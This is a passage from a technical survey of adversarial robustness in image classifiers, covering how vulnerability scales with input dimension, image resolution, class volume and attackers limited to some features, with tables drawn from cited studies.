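| Sum of all features | L2, 0.1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Both classifiers split the same data into equal halves. Under an L2 budget they are almost equally vulnerable, both close to the guaranteed minimum of 20%. Under the L-infinity cap, the first-feature classifier stays at the minimum while the other becomes completely vulnerable. The geometry of the cube therefore doesn't force L-infinity vulnerability to grow with d. In this example it grows because the other classifier relies a little on every feature.

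The first-feature classifier is useful only if the first feature determines the label. If the true label depended on the sum instead, the classifier would still be robust, but it would be wrong nearly half the time.

The ranking reverses for attackers who may make a few large changes. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved limits for every classifier over the space of all possible images. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, changing about 584 of the 150,528 values is enough to alter the label of nearly 98% of the images in any class that fills no more than half of that space. They also proved that classifying by the sum of all the values comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness to L0 and L1 changes. With 3,072 uniform features, moving the sum to its threshold takes a total change of 12.8 on average. Moving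 the first-feature classifier to its threshold takes only 0.25 on average, and changing one value is always enough to fool it.

Almost all images in Dai and Gifford's space look like static, so the result doesn't transfer directly to photographs. But they point out that it does apply to a person who labels images. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled images form a class that fills less than half the space, so a small change must be able to erase the meaning of most of them. Line drawings show how this can happen, since a few strokes change a small share of the pixels but can add a recognisable parachute to a picture of random noise.

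### Classes that fill very little of the space

All of Shafahi and colleagues' guarantees weaken as U rises. U is large when a class occupies little of the cube, because a class confined to a volume v must have a density of at least 1/v somewhere. They acknowledged this and compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 features, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. The CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack, which they attributed to the photographs being more varied and so having a lower U.

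If the images lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggested thickening the surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel, which makes U finite but not necessarily small. For example, uniform noise of up to 8/255 in either direction spreads a single image over a cube with sides of 16/255, where its density is about 16^d.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small volume. They considered data with d features inside a ball of radius 1. Removing an outer shell of thickness 0.1 leaves 0.9^d of the ball's volume, which is 0.003% with 100 features. No other region inside the ball keeps a larger share when it loses everything within 0.1 of its edge. The inputs that a classifier labels robustly are those left after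 removing everything within the attack's size of the edge of each class's region. So if a classifier misclassifies at most a share δ of inputs under an L2 attack of size ε, at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability in a volume of at most C × e^(−dε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated," a term easily confused with "concentration of measure." Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localized."

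Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny volume. Pal and colleagues therefore added a separation condition. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own set, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier makes errors on at most δ + γ of inputs under an L2 attack of size ε. This classifier assigns each class the points within ε of its set, with a rule for points where these regions overlap.

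One of their examples uses the sphere from Shafahi and colleagues' theorem. The first class lies near a chosen point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is unbounded near P, so V is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes. An attack of size 0.01 can push only 10% of the first class across the cut at any d, and almost none of the second class in high dimensions.

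### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localized. They used three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten image generators (ResynthDB). For each class they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, next most and so on. They then drew the smallest box aligned with those directions that contained every image. The box's volume is the product of its side lengths, and they reported

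λ = −ln(volume) / d.

A box with volume e^(−λd) has a typical side (the geometric mean) of e^(−λ). If λ stays constant, the volume shrinks exponentially with d. In the data, λ itself rose:

| Collection | Average λ, 32 pixels a side | Average λ, 96 pixels a side |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box fell from 0.45 to 0.05 as d grew from 3,072 to 27,648.

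With these volumes, the cube theorem guarantees almost nothing. Since U is at least e^(λd), the bound is positive only if the mean squared change per pixel exceeds roughly λ/π. For VegSeed, that threshold is 0.25 at the smaller size and 0.93 at the larger one, equivalent to changing every pixel by 50% or 96% of its full range. The attacks in the same paper typically needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

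The exact values of λ depend on artificially added images. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, fewer than the number of features, so a box around a class has no width in some directions and its volume is zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution of images.

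Even 30,000 images are barely enough for 27,648 features, which makes the narrowest sides of the box too short. For independent Gaussian data, this shortage alone would raise λ by about 0.37 between the two sizes, much less than the rise of 2.11 for VegSeed. The effect could be larger for VegSeed because altered copies of the same photographs aren't independent. The box also includes a lot of empty space around the images, which causes an error in the other direction. The evidence that image classes fill a tiny part of the cube is therefore strong, but the rate at which the volume shrinks is uncertain.

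The measurement also doesn't show that the classes are far apart. A box around all of VegSeed had a λ of 2.31 at 96 pixels a side, not far below the class average of 2.91, so much of the localization comes from properties that all these images share, such as neighbouring pixels being alike. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to assess for real images, so it is still unknown whether a robust classifier exists for these collections. A λ of 2.91 doesn't mean that a budget of 2.91 is safe, because Pal and colleagues' theorem uses a ball of radius 1 and this measurement uses the cube.

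### Every classifier and the classifiers we train

Trained networks can be vulnerable even when no theorem requires it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found larger versions of these same images easier to attack. The cube theorem, which assumes spread-out classes, can't explain this result because its guarantee weakened as the images grew.

In the two-sphere task, a perfect classifier is known to exist, so we can check whether training finds one. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network classifies both spheres perfectly if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, training found such a solution. With a million examples, 325 coefficients were out of range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random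 point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along one badly fitted axis.

They also started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, and adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps. The average loss on test data kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because the network could become more confident on typical points by bending the boundary in rare directions. Ordinary training moved the network away from a robust solution, a failure similar to the one that Vardi and colleagues' theorem in the previous section describes for two-layer ReLU networks.

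Better training might not always be practical. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They give evidence against the data explanation by proving that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists and computing time is unlimited.

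Bubeck and colleagues illustrated the third reason with a task that hides two well-separated classes in a few random directions of otherwise Gaussian data. The classes match a Gaussian so closely in their averages, variances and many higher moments that those directions are hard to detect. A simple linear rule classifies the data accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier also exists, but any algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data needs a number of queries exponential in d to find it. This limit applies to most standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent. Nearest-neighbour methods are an exception, although Bubeck and colleagues expect the task to be hard for them too. The task shows that computation can be the obstacle to robustness, but it is artificial, so the result may not apply to photographs.

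## What happens when the same images are given more pixels?

Researchers resize the same pictures to separate the effect of dimension from other differences between datasets. Some enlarge small images by copying or interpolating pixels, which raises the input dimension d without adding detail. Others shrink large photographs to several sizes, so the larger versions show detail that the smaller ones lack. Extra pixels help the defender much more in the second case.

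### Copying every pixel

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the 28 × 28 MNIST digits to 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They trained a network on each version, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger input, and attacked the networks under L2 budgets. After ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool at the same budget. The theory for random networks predicts instead that a fixed L2 budget does equal damage at every size.

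The paper blames the training process, because it also proves that the enlarged digits allow classifiers that are just as good. Suppose each pixel becomes a b × b block. The proof has two halves:

1. A defender with enlarged digits can average each block back into one pixel and pass the result to a classifier for 28 × 28 digits. Averaging turns a change of L2 length bε into one of length at most ε. The combined classifier therefore withstands changes b times as long as the small classifier does.
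2. No classifier for enlarged digits can beat the best of these. If one did, a defender with ordinary digits could copy each pixel into a block and use that classifier. Copying turns a change of length ε into one of length exactly bε, so this defender would do better than the best possible classifier for small digits, which is a contradiction.

The averaging step works because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Within a block of b² pixels, the square of the change in the average is therefore at most 1/b² times the sum of the squared pixel changes. Summing over the blocks and taking the square root shows that the averaged perturbation is at most 1/b as long as the original.

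The best achievable L2 robustness is therefore four times as large at 112 pixels a side as at 28. The L2 norm of the digit images also grows fourfold, so the limit stays at the same fraction of the norm.

The same two steps work for L-infinity. Copying a pixel doesn't alter the largest change, and the average of several changes no larger than ε is itself no larger than ε. If the best possible classifier for small digits resists changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on 95% of them, the best classifier for enlarged digits does too, for any b. An L-infinity attacker can make a larger total change when there are more copied pixels, but the defender can offset this by averaging the copies.

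Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem. The L2 budget needed for a given success rate doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again when they grew from 56 to 112. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks operate near the theoretical limit, partly because they also switch abruptly from robust to vulnerable at a critical budget. The doubling suggests that adversarial training taught the networks to treat each block roughly as one pixel. It is weak evidence that they are near the limit, since any classifier that begins by averaging each block would show the same doubling, even if the rest of the classifier were poor.

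### Why ordinary training doesn't learn to average

In an enlarged digit, the pixels within a block always have the same value, so the training data show how the label depends on a block's average but not how it depends on differences within the block. In a fully connected first layer, plain gradient descent leaves the weights on these differences at their random starting values. The differences account for three of every four directions in the input space with 2 × 2 blocks, and fifteen of every sixteen with 4 × 4 blocks.

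These leftover weights have no effect on clean digits, but an attacker can use them. In a linear model whose weights start with variance 1/d, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 and exploits only the leftover differences between weights within a block can shift the score by about 0.4 at 56 pixels a side, 0.9 at 112 and 1.8 at 224. A penalty on large weights would slowly remove this weakness, because fitting the data does not counteract the penalty on the leftover weights. Adversarial training removes it more directly, because attacked digits do vary within a block and the network learns to ignore that variation.

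### CIFAR-10 from 32 to 256 pixels a side

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the most detailed copying experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side, which raised d from 3,072 to 196,608. The networks had the same number of parameters at every size, and their filters sampled pixels further apart on larger images to cover a similar part of the picture. They trained one network for each combination of image size and strength of PGD training, then attacked held-out images with PGD at a cap of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

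After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grew roughly as √d, which increases by a factor of eight over this range. The share of images whose label the attack could change rose with the norm. Clean accuracy was the same at all four image sizes.

Stronger PGD training weakened this trend and eventually removed it. Accuracy barely suffered at first, but it began to fall when the training cap reached about 0.01% of the pixel range, which is roughly where the dependence on d disappeared. At any given accuracy, PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size. This is expected from the L-infinity argument above, because copying pixels doesn't change what the best classifier can achieve under a given cap.

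The gradients also show that ordinary training doesn't achieve the protection that copying pixels could give against an L2 attacker. A classifier that averaged each 8 × 8 block would have an L2 gradient norm one eighth as large at 256 pixels wide as at 32. But the L2 norm of a gradient with d components is at least its L1 norm divided by √d, and the L1 norm grew as √d, so the L2 norm can't have fallen in this way.

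Training length also affected the results. On the 256-pixel images, with little or no PGD training, test error kept falling throughout, but test loss began to rise after about 40 passes through the data, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping at the lowest test loss made the network slightly less accurate but much less vulnerable. Comparisons between image sizes could therefore change depending on when training stops.

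### When larger images show more detail

Averaging copied pixels loses no information, so they are an easy case for a defender who knows about them. Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that averaging would remove. To study such photographs, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet categories into 12 classes, with about 80,000 photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, and shrank them to make the smaller versions.

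Vulnerability depended on size much as before. But with PGD training, networks now reached much better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. Shrinking every photograph before classification as a defense discards detail that a robustly trained network can use.

Losing detail may also explain an irregular result in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* by Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019). They resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, and trained ordinary networks at each size. They then measured what share of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly after four attacks: FGSM, FGSM after a random step, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance L2 attack.

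Robustness mostly fell as images grew. But against every attack except Carlini and Wagner's, it was also poor at the smallest sizes, so it rose before it fell. Sun and colleagues suggest that networks overfit when the input is very small, and note that clean accuracy also dropped there. A simpler explanation is that heavy shrinking makes digits or objects from different classes look more alike, so a smaller change can turn one into another. Both explanations fit the drop in clean accuracy, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

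They advise resizing images to a suitable size before classifying them. This is reasonable for a network with ordinary training, but the 12-class experiment suggests that it is less useful for a defender who can use adversarial training on the full-size images.

### 192 networks at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (June 2026) ran the largest study of this kind. They took the three collections whose volumes they had measured, VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB, and shrank the images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The task is to identify which of 15 vegetable seeds an image shows in VegSeed, which of 30 foods it shows in Food-30, and which image generator made it in ResynthDB.

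They trained four architectures at each image size: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each architecture had four versions: one with no defence, one with adversarial training, one with JPEG compression of the input, and one that automatically removed noise from the input. That makes 64 networks per collection and 192 in total. They trained and tested each network on only one image size.

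The attack was L2 PGD, with a budget so large that it never limited the perturbation, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. The table shows the mean squared error, in millionths, at which the attack succeeded on 90% of images for the most robust network at each size. The figures for targeted attacks are averages over the possible target labels.

| Collection | Attack | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
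|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Any wrong label | 670 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed | Chosen label | 2,600 | 330 | 160 | 97 |
| Food-30 | Any wrong label | 320 | 150 | 87 | 57 |
| Food-30 | Chosen label | 1,100 | 470 | 250 | 150 |
| ResynthDB | Any wrong label | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| ResynthDB | Chosen label | 250 | 85 | 16 | 13 |

The values in every row fall from left to right. The untargeted figure drops about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and more than 20-fold for ResynthDB. The pattern also held at success rates other than 90%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect was strongest for ResynthDB because networks have to identify a generator from weaker cues. This agrees with the worked example of two Gaussian classes, where many faint features raise clean accuracy but a small change to each is enough to cancel it.

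### The same results as L2 lengths

The mean squared error can fall even if the attacker needs a longer change in total. To recover the L2 length, multiply by d and take the square root. The conversion for the adversarially trained ResNet50 on Food-30 is:

| Pixels a side | Features, d | Mean squared error | Typical change per feature | Total L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
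| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 0.012 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 0.0093 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 0.0075 | 5.2 |

The typical change per feature fell by more than half, while the total length of the perturbation rose by a factor of 2.6. With more pixels, the same network design therefore became easier to attack under a fixed root-mean-square budget and harder to attack under a fixed L2 budget. An attacker allowed a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per feature can reach 90% success at 400 pixels but not at 64, while an attacker with an L2 budget of 3 can reach it at 64 pixels but not at 400.

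The typical change per feature gives a lower limit on the L-infinity cap needed to fool the model, because a cap of e on every feature can't produce a mean squared error above e². If the L2 attack came close to the smallest possible changes, fooling 90% of images would require a cap of at least 0.018 at 64 pixels and 0.0075 at 400. The cap needed could be higher at either size, because an L2 attack may change some pixels much more than others. These figures therefore suggest greater L-infinity vulnerability at 400 pixels but don't measure it.

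From 64 to 400 pixels a side, d grows 39-fold, so the L2 length rises whenever the mean squared error falls by less than that. On Food-30, the length rose for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. On ResynthDB, it rose for every EfficientNet and CLIP combination, but fell for seven of the eight MobileNet and ResNet50 combinations and stayed about level for the other. For the adversarially trained MobileNet there, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so that network became easier to fool under both kinds of budget.

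In these results, larger images do not consistently protect against a fixed L2 budget. The random-network theory predicts a roughly constant L2 distance, and the results fall above or below that prediction depending on the task and architecture.

### What else changed with the image size

The CLIP model first resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so its encoder receives 150,528 features whether the original had 64 pixels a side or 400. The mean squared error needed to fool the undefended CLIP model on Food-30 still fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths as the originals got larger, a similar ratio to that for the undefended ResNet50. A larger encoder input can't be the cause, but the larger photographs do contain more detail and let the attacker control more pixels before resizing.

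The settings for adversarial training may also have favoured the smaller images. The training attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, it could move an image by no more than 2.0. Spread evenly, that is 0.018 per feature at 64 pixels a side but only 0.003 at 400, so the networks for large images would have trained against much fainter changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks without adversarial training showed the same downward trend.

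As with the enlarged digits, a defender could average each 4 × 4 block of a 256-pixel food photograph and pass the result to the adversarially trained ResNet50 for 64-pixel images. Averaging can't increase the mean squared error of the attacker's change, so the attacker would need an error of about 0.000316 for 90% success, compared with 0.0000865 against the ResNet50 trained at 256 pixels. The comparison is approximate because the small photographs were made by bilinear interpolation, not exact block averaging. Since the 256-pixel photographs allow a more robust classifier, the extra vulnerability comes from the networks that training produced.

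The classifier for small images would probably make more mistakes on clean images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that such networks typically had lower clean accuracy. Under very small perturbations, the networks for larger images could therefore classify more images correctly, and they fell behind only as the perturbations grew.

### Choosing the wrong label

Forcing a particular label always took a larger change than forcing any error, but the difference was modest. On Food-30, the average mean squared error for a targeted attack was 3.56 times the untargeted figure at 64 pixels a side and 2.63 times at 400. On VegSeed, the ratio fell from 3.82 to 2.25. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.46 to 2.27 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.90 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations at that size are so small. For the hardest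 target class, the ratio at 400 pixels was between 3.15 and 6.48, and attacks could in practice reach every target class from every source class.

The shrinking gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, which the paper treats as support for its theorem on targeted attacks, supports it only to a limited extent. Converted into L2 lengths, the gap on Food-30 grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the theorem's proof allows the same extra length at every input dimension d. These localized image classes also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The experiments do show that targeted attacks get easier per pixel in larger images, but the theorem probably isn't the reason.

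### Larger images at test time only

All of these experiments trained a new network for each image size. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) instead adversarially trained networks on 224 × 224 photographs with an L-infinity cap of 4/255, then tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels a side without further training. They rescaled and cropped each photograph so that the input covered the same part of it at every size.

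For all eight networks, robust accuracy peaked at an image size of 256 or 288 pixels, above the training size, even though a larger image gives an attacker with a fixed cap more pixels to change. The gains at the best size ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network.

| L-infinity cap | 192 pixels | 224 pixels (training size) | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
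|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At a cap of 4/255, most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from better clean accuracy. Moving from 224 to 256 pixels adds 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Among images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, the attack's success rate hardly changes, at 26.1% for 224 pixels, 25.5% for 256 and 26.7% for 320. At 8/255, the success rate rises from 59.9% at 224 pixels to 63.9% at 320, and robust accuracy drops by 2.5 points even though clean accuracy is higher.

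Singh and colleagues also tested L2 attacks, starting with a budget of 2 at 224 pixels and increasing it in proportion to the image's side length. Robust accuracy improved only marginally under this rule. They point out that the rule may favour the attacker, who can concentrate the larger budget on a few pixels. A budget of 2 is enough to change four values by the full brightness range, while the scaled budget of 3.4 at 384 pixels is enough to change eleven.

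### Why the test-time result differs

The ImageNet networks had been trained to resist L-infinity attacks before the images were enlarged. This result agrees with that of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks stopped becoming more vulnerable as image size increased once PGD training was strong enough. L-infinity vulnerability grew strongly with image size in networks with little or no adversarial training.

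Keeping the same weights probably also matters. A network built for a larger input usually has a larger L1 gradient norm at initialization, but testing an existing network on a larger image adds no random weights. A ConvNeXt averages its final features over all positions in the image, so each position contributes less when there are more of them. This resembles average pooling, which can keep the L1 gradient norm from growing.

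The range of sizes is also much narrower. Going from 224 to 256 pixels per side raises d by 31%, while going from 64 to 400 raises it 39-fold. The new pixels also add real detail, at least when the original photograph is large enough, so clean accuracy improves along with the damage an attacker can do.

Which effect is larger depends on the size of the budget. The ConvNeXt-B does better at 320 pixels than at 224 with a cap of 2/255 or 4/255, and worse with 6/255 or 8/255. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' networks also did better with larger images under very small perturbations and worse under larger ones. An experimenter who tests only one budget could therefore find that extra pixels help or that they hurt, even with the same photographs and network.

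## What if the attacker can change only some of the features?

A fraudster may control what they write on a loan application but not their repayment history, and someone who tampers with a car's camera may have no access to its radar. The number of input features, d, can therefore be much larger than the number the attacker can change, k. Adding pixels to an image normally increases both, so the experiments in the previous section can't separate their effects.

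Whether an attacker can change all the features or only some matters in vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different columns of data about the same people. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) studies this setting and measures robustness with a version of PGD that changes only a designated "attackable" subset of the features, each by at most ε.

### The budget a restricted attacker needs

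Godfrey and colleagues kept trained networks fixed and varied only k and the budget. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For each image they drew a new random set of k pixel values, ran 16 steps of PGD on those values alone, and recorded whether the network gave a wrong label. Images the network already misclassified count as successes, so the ImageNet success rate starts at about 27% with no attack.

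Under L-infinity and L2 budgets, the curves of success against budget had nearly the same shape for every k. They differed only in how far they were stretched along the budget axis, and success depended on a single quantity:

ε × (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For L-infinity, q is 1 and the quantity is εk/d. For L2, q is 2 and it is ε√(k/d).

A linear model gives the same rule. With every feature available, the attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖_q, as in the earlier dual-norm derivation. With only a set S of k features available, the weights outside S no longer count, and the largest shift is

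ε × (sum of |w_i|^q over the features in S)^(1/q).

Each feature has a k/d chance of being in a random S, so the sum over S is on average k/d of the sum over all features. Taking the qth root gives a shift of about (k/d)^(1/q) × ε‖w‖_q. To restore the original shift, the attacker has to multiply the budget by (d/k)^(1/q).

| Share of features the attacker can change | L-infinity budget needed | L2 budget needed |
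|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 4 times | 2 times |
| A tenth (such as 50 of 500) | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| A hundredth | 100 times | 10 times |

Limiting which features the attacker can change weakens an L2 attack less than an L-infinity attack, because the L2 attacker can move the budget to the features they still control. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights of 0.01. An L2 budget of 1 changes every feature by 0.01 and shifts the score by 1. If the attacker controls only 2,500 features, the same budget changes each by 0.02 and shifts the score by 0.5. An L-infinity attacker with a cap of 0.01 also starts with a shift of 1, but the remaining features are already at their cap, so the shift drops to 0.25.

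The bottom row of the table is less reliable for L-infinity. Multiplying a cap of 1/255 by 100 lets each pixel change by up to 39% of the brightness range. Many pixels can't move that far in the harmful direction, and a linear approximation may not hold over that distance.

The rule also describes an average over random sets of features. If ten of 10,000 features have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, a random set of 100 includes none of those ten about 90% of the time. The attacker then usually has no effect and occasionally does far better than the rule predicts.

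### Agreement with earlier theory

The L2 version matches Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/k) theorem on the distance to the boundary in random directions. Godfrey and colleagues measured success rates instead and extended the scaling to L-infinity.

The theorem for curved boundaries requires a flatter boundary as k shrinks, because the attacker has to travel further to cross it. The curvature it allows is proportional to k/d, so the boundary must be 100 times flatter when the attacker can use only 1% of the directions than when all are available. Fawzi and colleagues also tried directions that weren't fully random, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". With d/k at 228, the rule predicts a change about 15 times the minimum length. The resulting message was still invisible in the photograph and changed the network's label.

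Godfrey and colleagues think their results support the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour. They also compared the results with the geometric bounds of Shafahi and colleagues. Applied to a restricted attacker, those bounds suggest that the L2 or L-infinity budget needed shouldn't depend on k, which doesn't match the experiments. This mismatch doesn't refute the bounds, because they come from a chain of inequalities and were meant to show that adversarial examples exist, not how attack success scales.

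### When success drops

Godfrey and colleagues report that attack success fell significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. This seems to conflict with the table above, where losing control of three quarters of the features already quadruples the L-infinity budget needed. The results probably differ because many of the budgets they tested were much larger than an attack on all the features needed. An attacker with ten times the necessary budget can lose control of nine tenths of the features and still succeed.

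The earlier example of two Gaussian classes shows how the threshold moves. With 10,000 features, a signal of 0.1 per feature and equal weights, an L-infinity attacker who controls a share f of the features reduces accuracy to Φ((0.1 − fε) × 100). When the cap ε is 0.15, accuracy is practically zero if the attacker controls every feature but 99% if they control half. When ε is 1.5, accuracy is practically zero even if they control only 10% of the features, and returns to 99% at 5%. Protecting half the features could therefore give almost complete robustness or none, depending on the attacker's budget.

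### Why L1 budgets are harder to predict

For an L1 budget, q is infinite, so (k/d)^(1/q) equals 1 and the rule predicts that losing features doesn't reduce the damage. That can't be right for small k, because a random set of k features includes the L1 attacker's best target, the feature with the largest weight, with probability only k/d. When that feature is missing, the reduction in damage depends on how much smaller the largest remaining weight is.

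Godfrey and colleagues estimated how much more budget such an attacker needs, assuming normally distributed weights. For MNIST's 784 features, their formula implies that an attacker who can change 78 features needs about 1.3 times the full attacker's L1 budget, and one who can change 8 needs about 2.1 times. The corresponding L2 figures are 3.2 and 9.9. On MNIST, the success curves converged once k, the number of features the attacker can change, was a large enough share of d, the total number of features. The correction worked reasonably well at the smallest values of k but overcorrected at low to moderate values.

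The attack was also unreliable. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its measured success fell at the largest L1 budgets, although a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. Changing only the pixel value with the steepest slope at each step, the best choice under the linear theory, worked about as well at small budgets but failed on ImageNet. A likely reason is that 16 such steps can alter at most 16 of the 150,528 values.

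L1 attacks may also depend less on a few pixels than the linear picture suggests. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to each pixel value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, a cap of 32/255 or lower kept at least 95% of the original success rate. One attack on an ImageNet ResNet50 with an L1 budget of 20 succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255. Using the whole budget under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 pixel values, compared with 20 if each can change by the full range.

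Many pixels therefore seem to have slopes steep enough to be useful, so an L1 attacker may lose little without the steepest few. However, Shirian and colleagues capped the changes without removing any features, and adversarially trained networks responded less consistently.

### Directions chosen for their effect

An attacker who can choose where to make changes can do much better than one confined to a random subspace. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) describes this advantage with a single number, the alignment α. If the gradient of the model's score at an input is rescaled to length 1, α is the length of its projection onto the attacker's subspace. For a linear classifier, an L2 attacker with budget ε who is confined to the subspace is exactly as strong as an unrestricted attacker with budget αε.

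A random k-dimensional subspace has an alignment of about √(k/d), which gives the L2 rule again. With 10,000 independent standard normal features and a linear boundary through the origin, an attacker limited to 100 random directions has an alignment of about 0.1. An L2 budget of 10, a tenth of a typical input's length, then has the same effect as a budget of 1 for an unrestricted attacker, and still flips about 68% of labels.

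If the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions, an attacker can collect them and use the directions they share. For example, if ten directions hold 90% of the average squared length of the rescaled gradients, a theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues implies that the alignment is at least 0.5 on at least 87% of inputs, regardless of d. Ten random directions out of 10,000 would have an alignment of about 0.03. A subspace at right angles to a linear classifier's weights has an alignment of zero, so no perturbation within it can change a label, however large the budget.

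*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already proposed that shared directions of this kind partly explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on most natural images. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the main shared direction from 1,000 gradients and perturbed separate test inputs along it. The share of labels that flipped rose rapidly with the budget. Their theory covers two-class problems under L2 budgets. For neural networks, it applies only when most of the weights stay at or near their random starting values.

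Image attackers can also choose a good subspace without seeing any gradients, because smooth patterns work well. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, limited an attack on an ImageNet ResNet50 to combinations of slowly varying waves. Such an attack can change every pixel, but cannot change neighbouring pixels independently. With 2,352 dimensions, 1/64 of the total, it still fooled the network on every image, with changes about 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack. A random subspace of that size would require changes 8 times as long. With 588 dimensions, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of images with changes 2.4 times as long, while a random subspace would require changes 16 times as long. With 147 dimensions, success dropped to 56%.

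Smooth patterns seem to work because ImageNet networks use them to tell classes apart. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a network on 100-dimensional data with one informative direction. The median L2 distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along that direction, 27.9 within a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 within a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the informative direction. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. Swapping the low and high frequencies in the training images largely moved the nearby boundaries to the high frequencies, so the pattern comes at least partly from the data. On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even, which suggests that a low-frequency attack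 has less of an advantage there.

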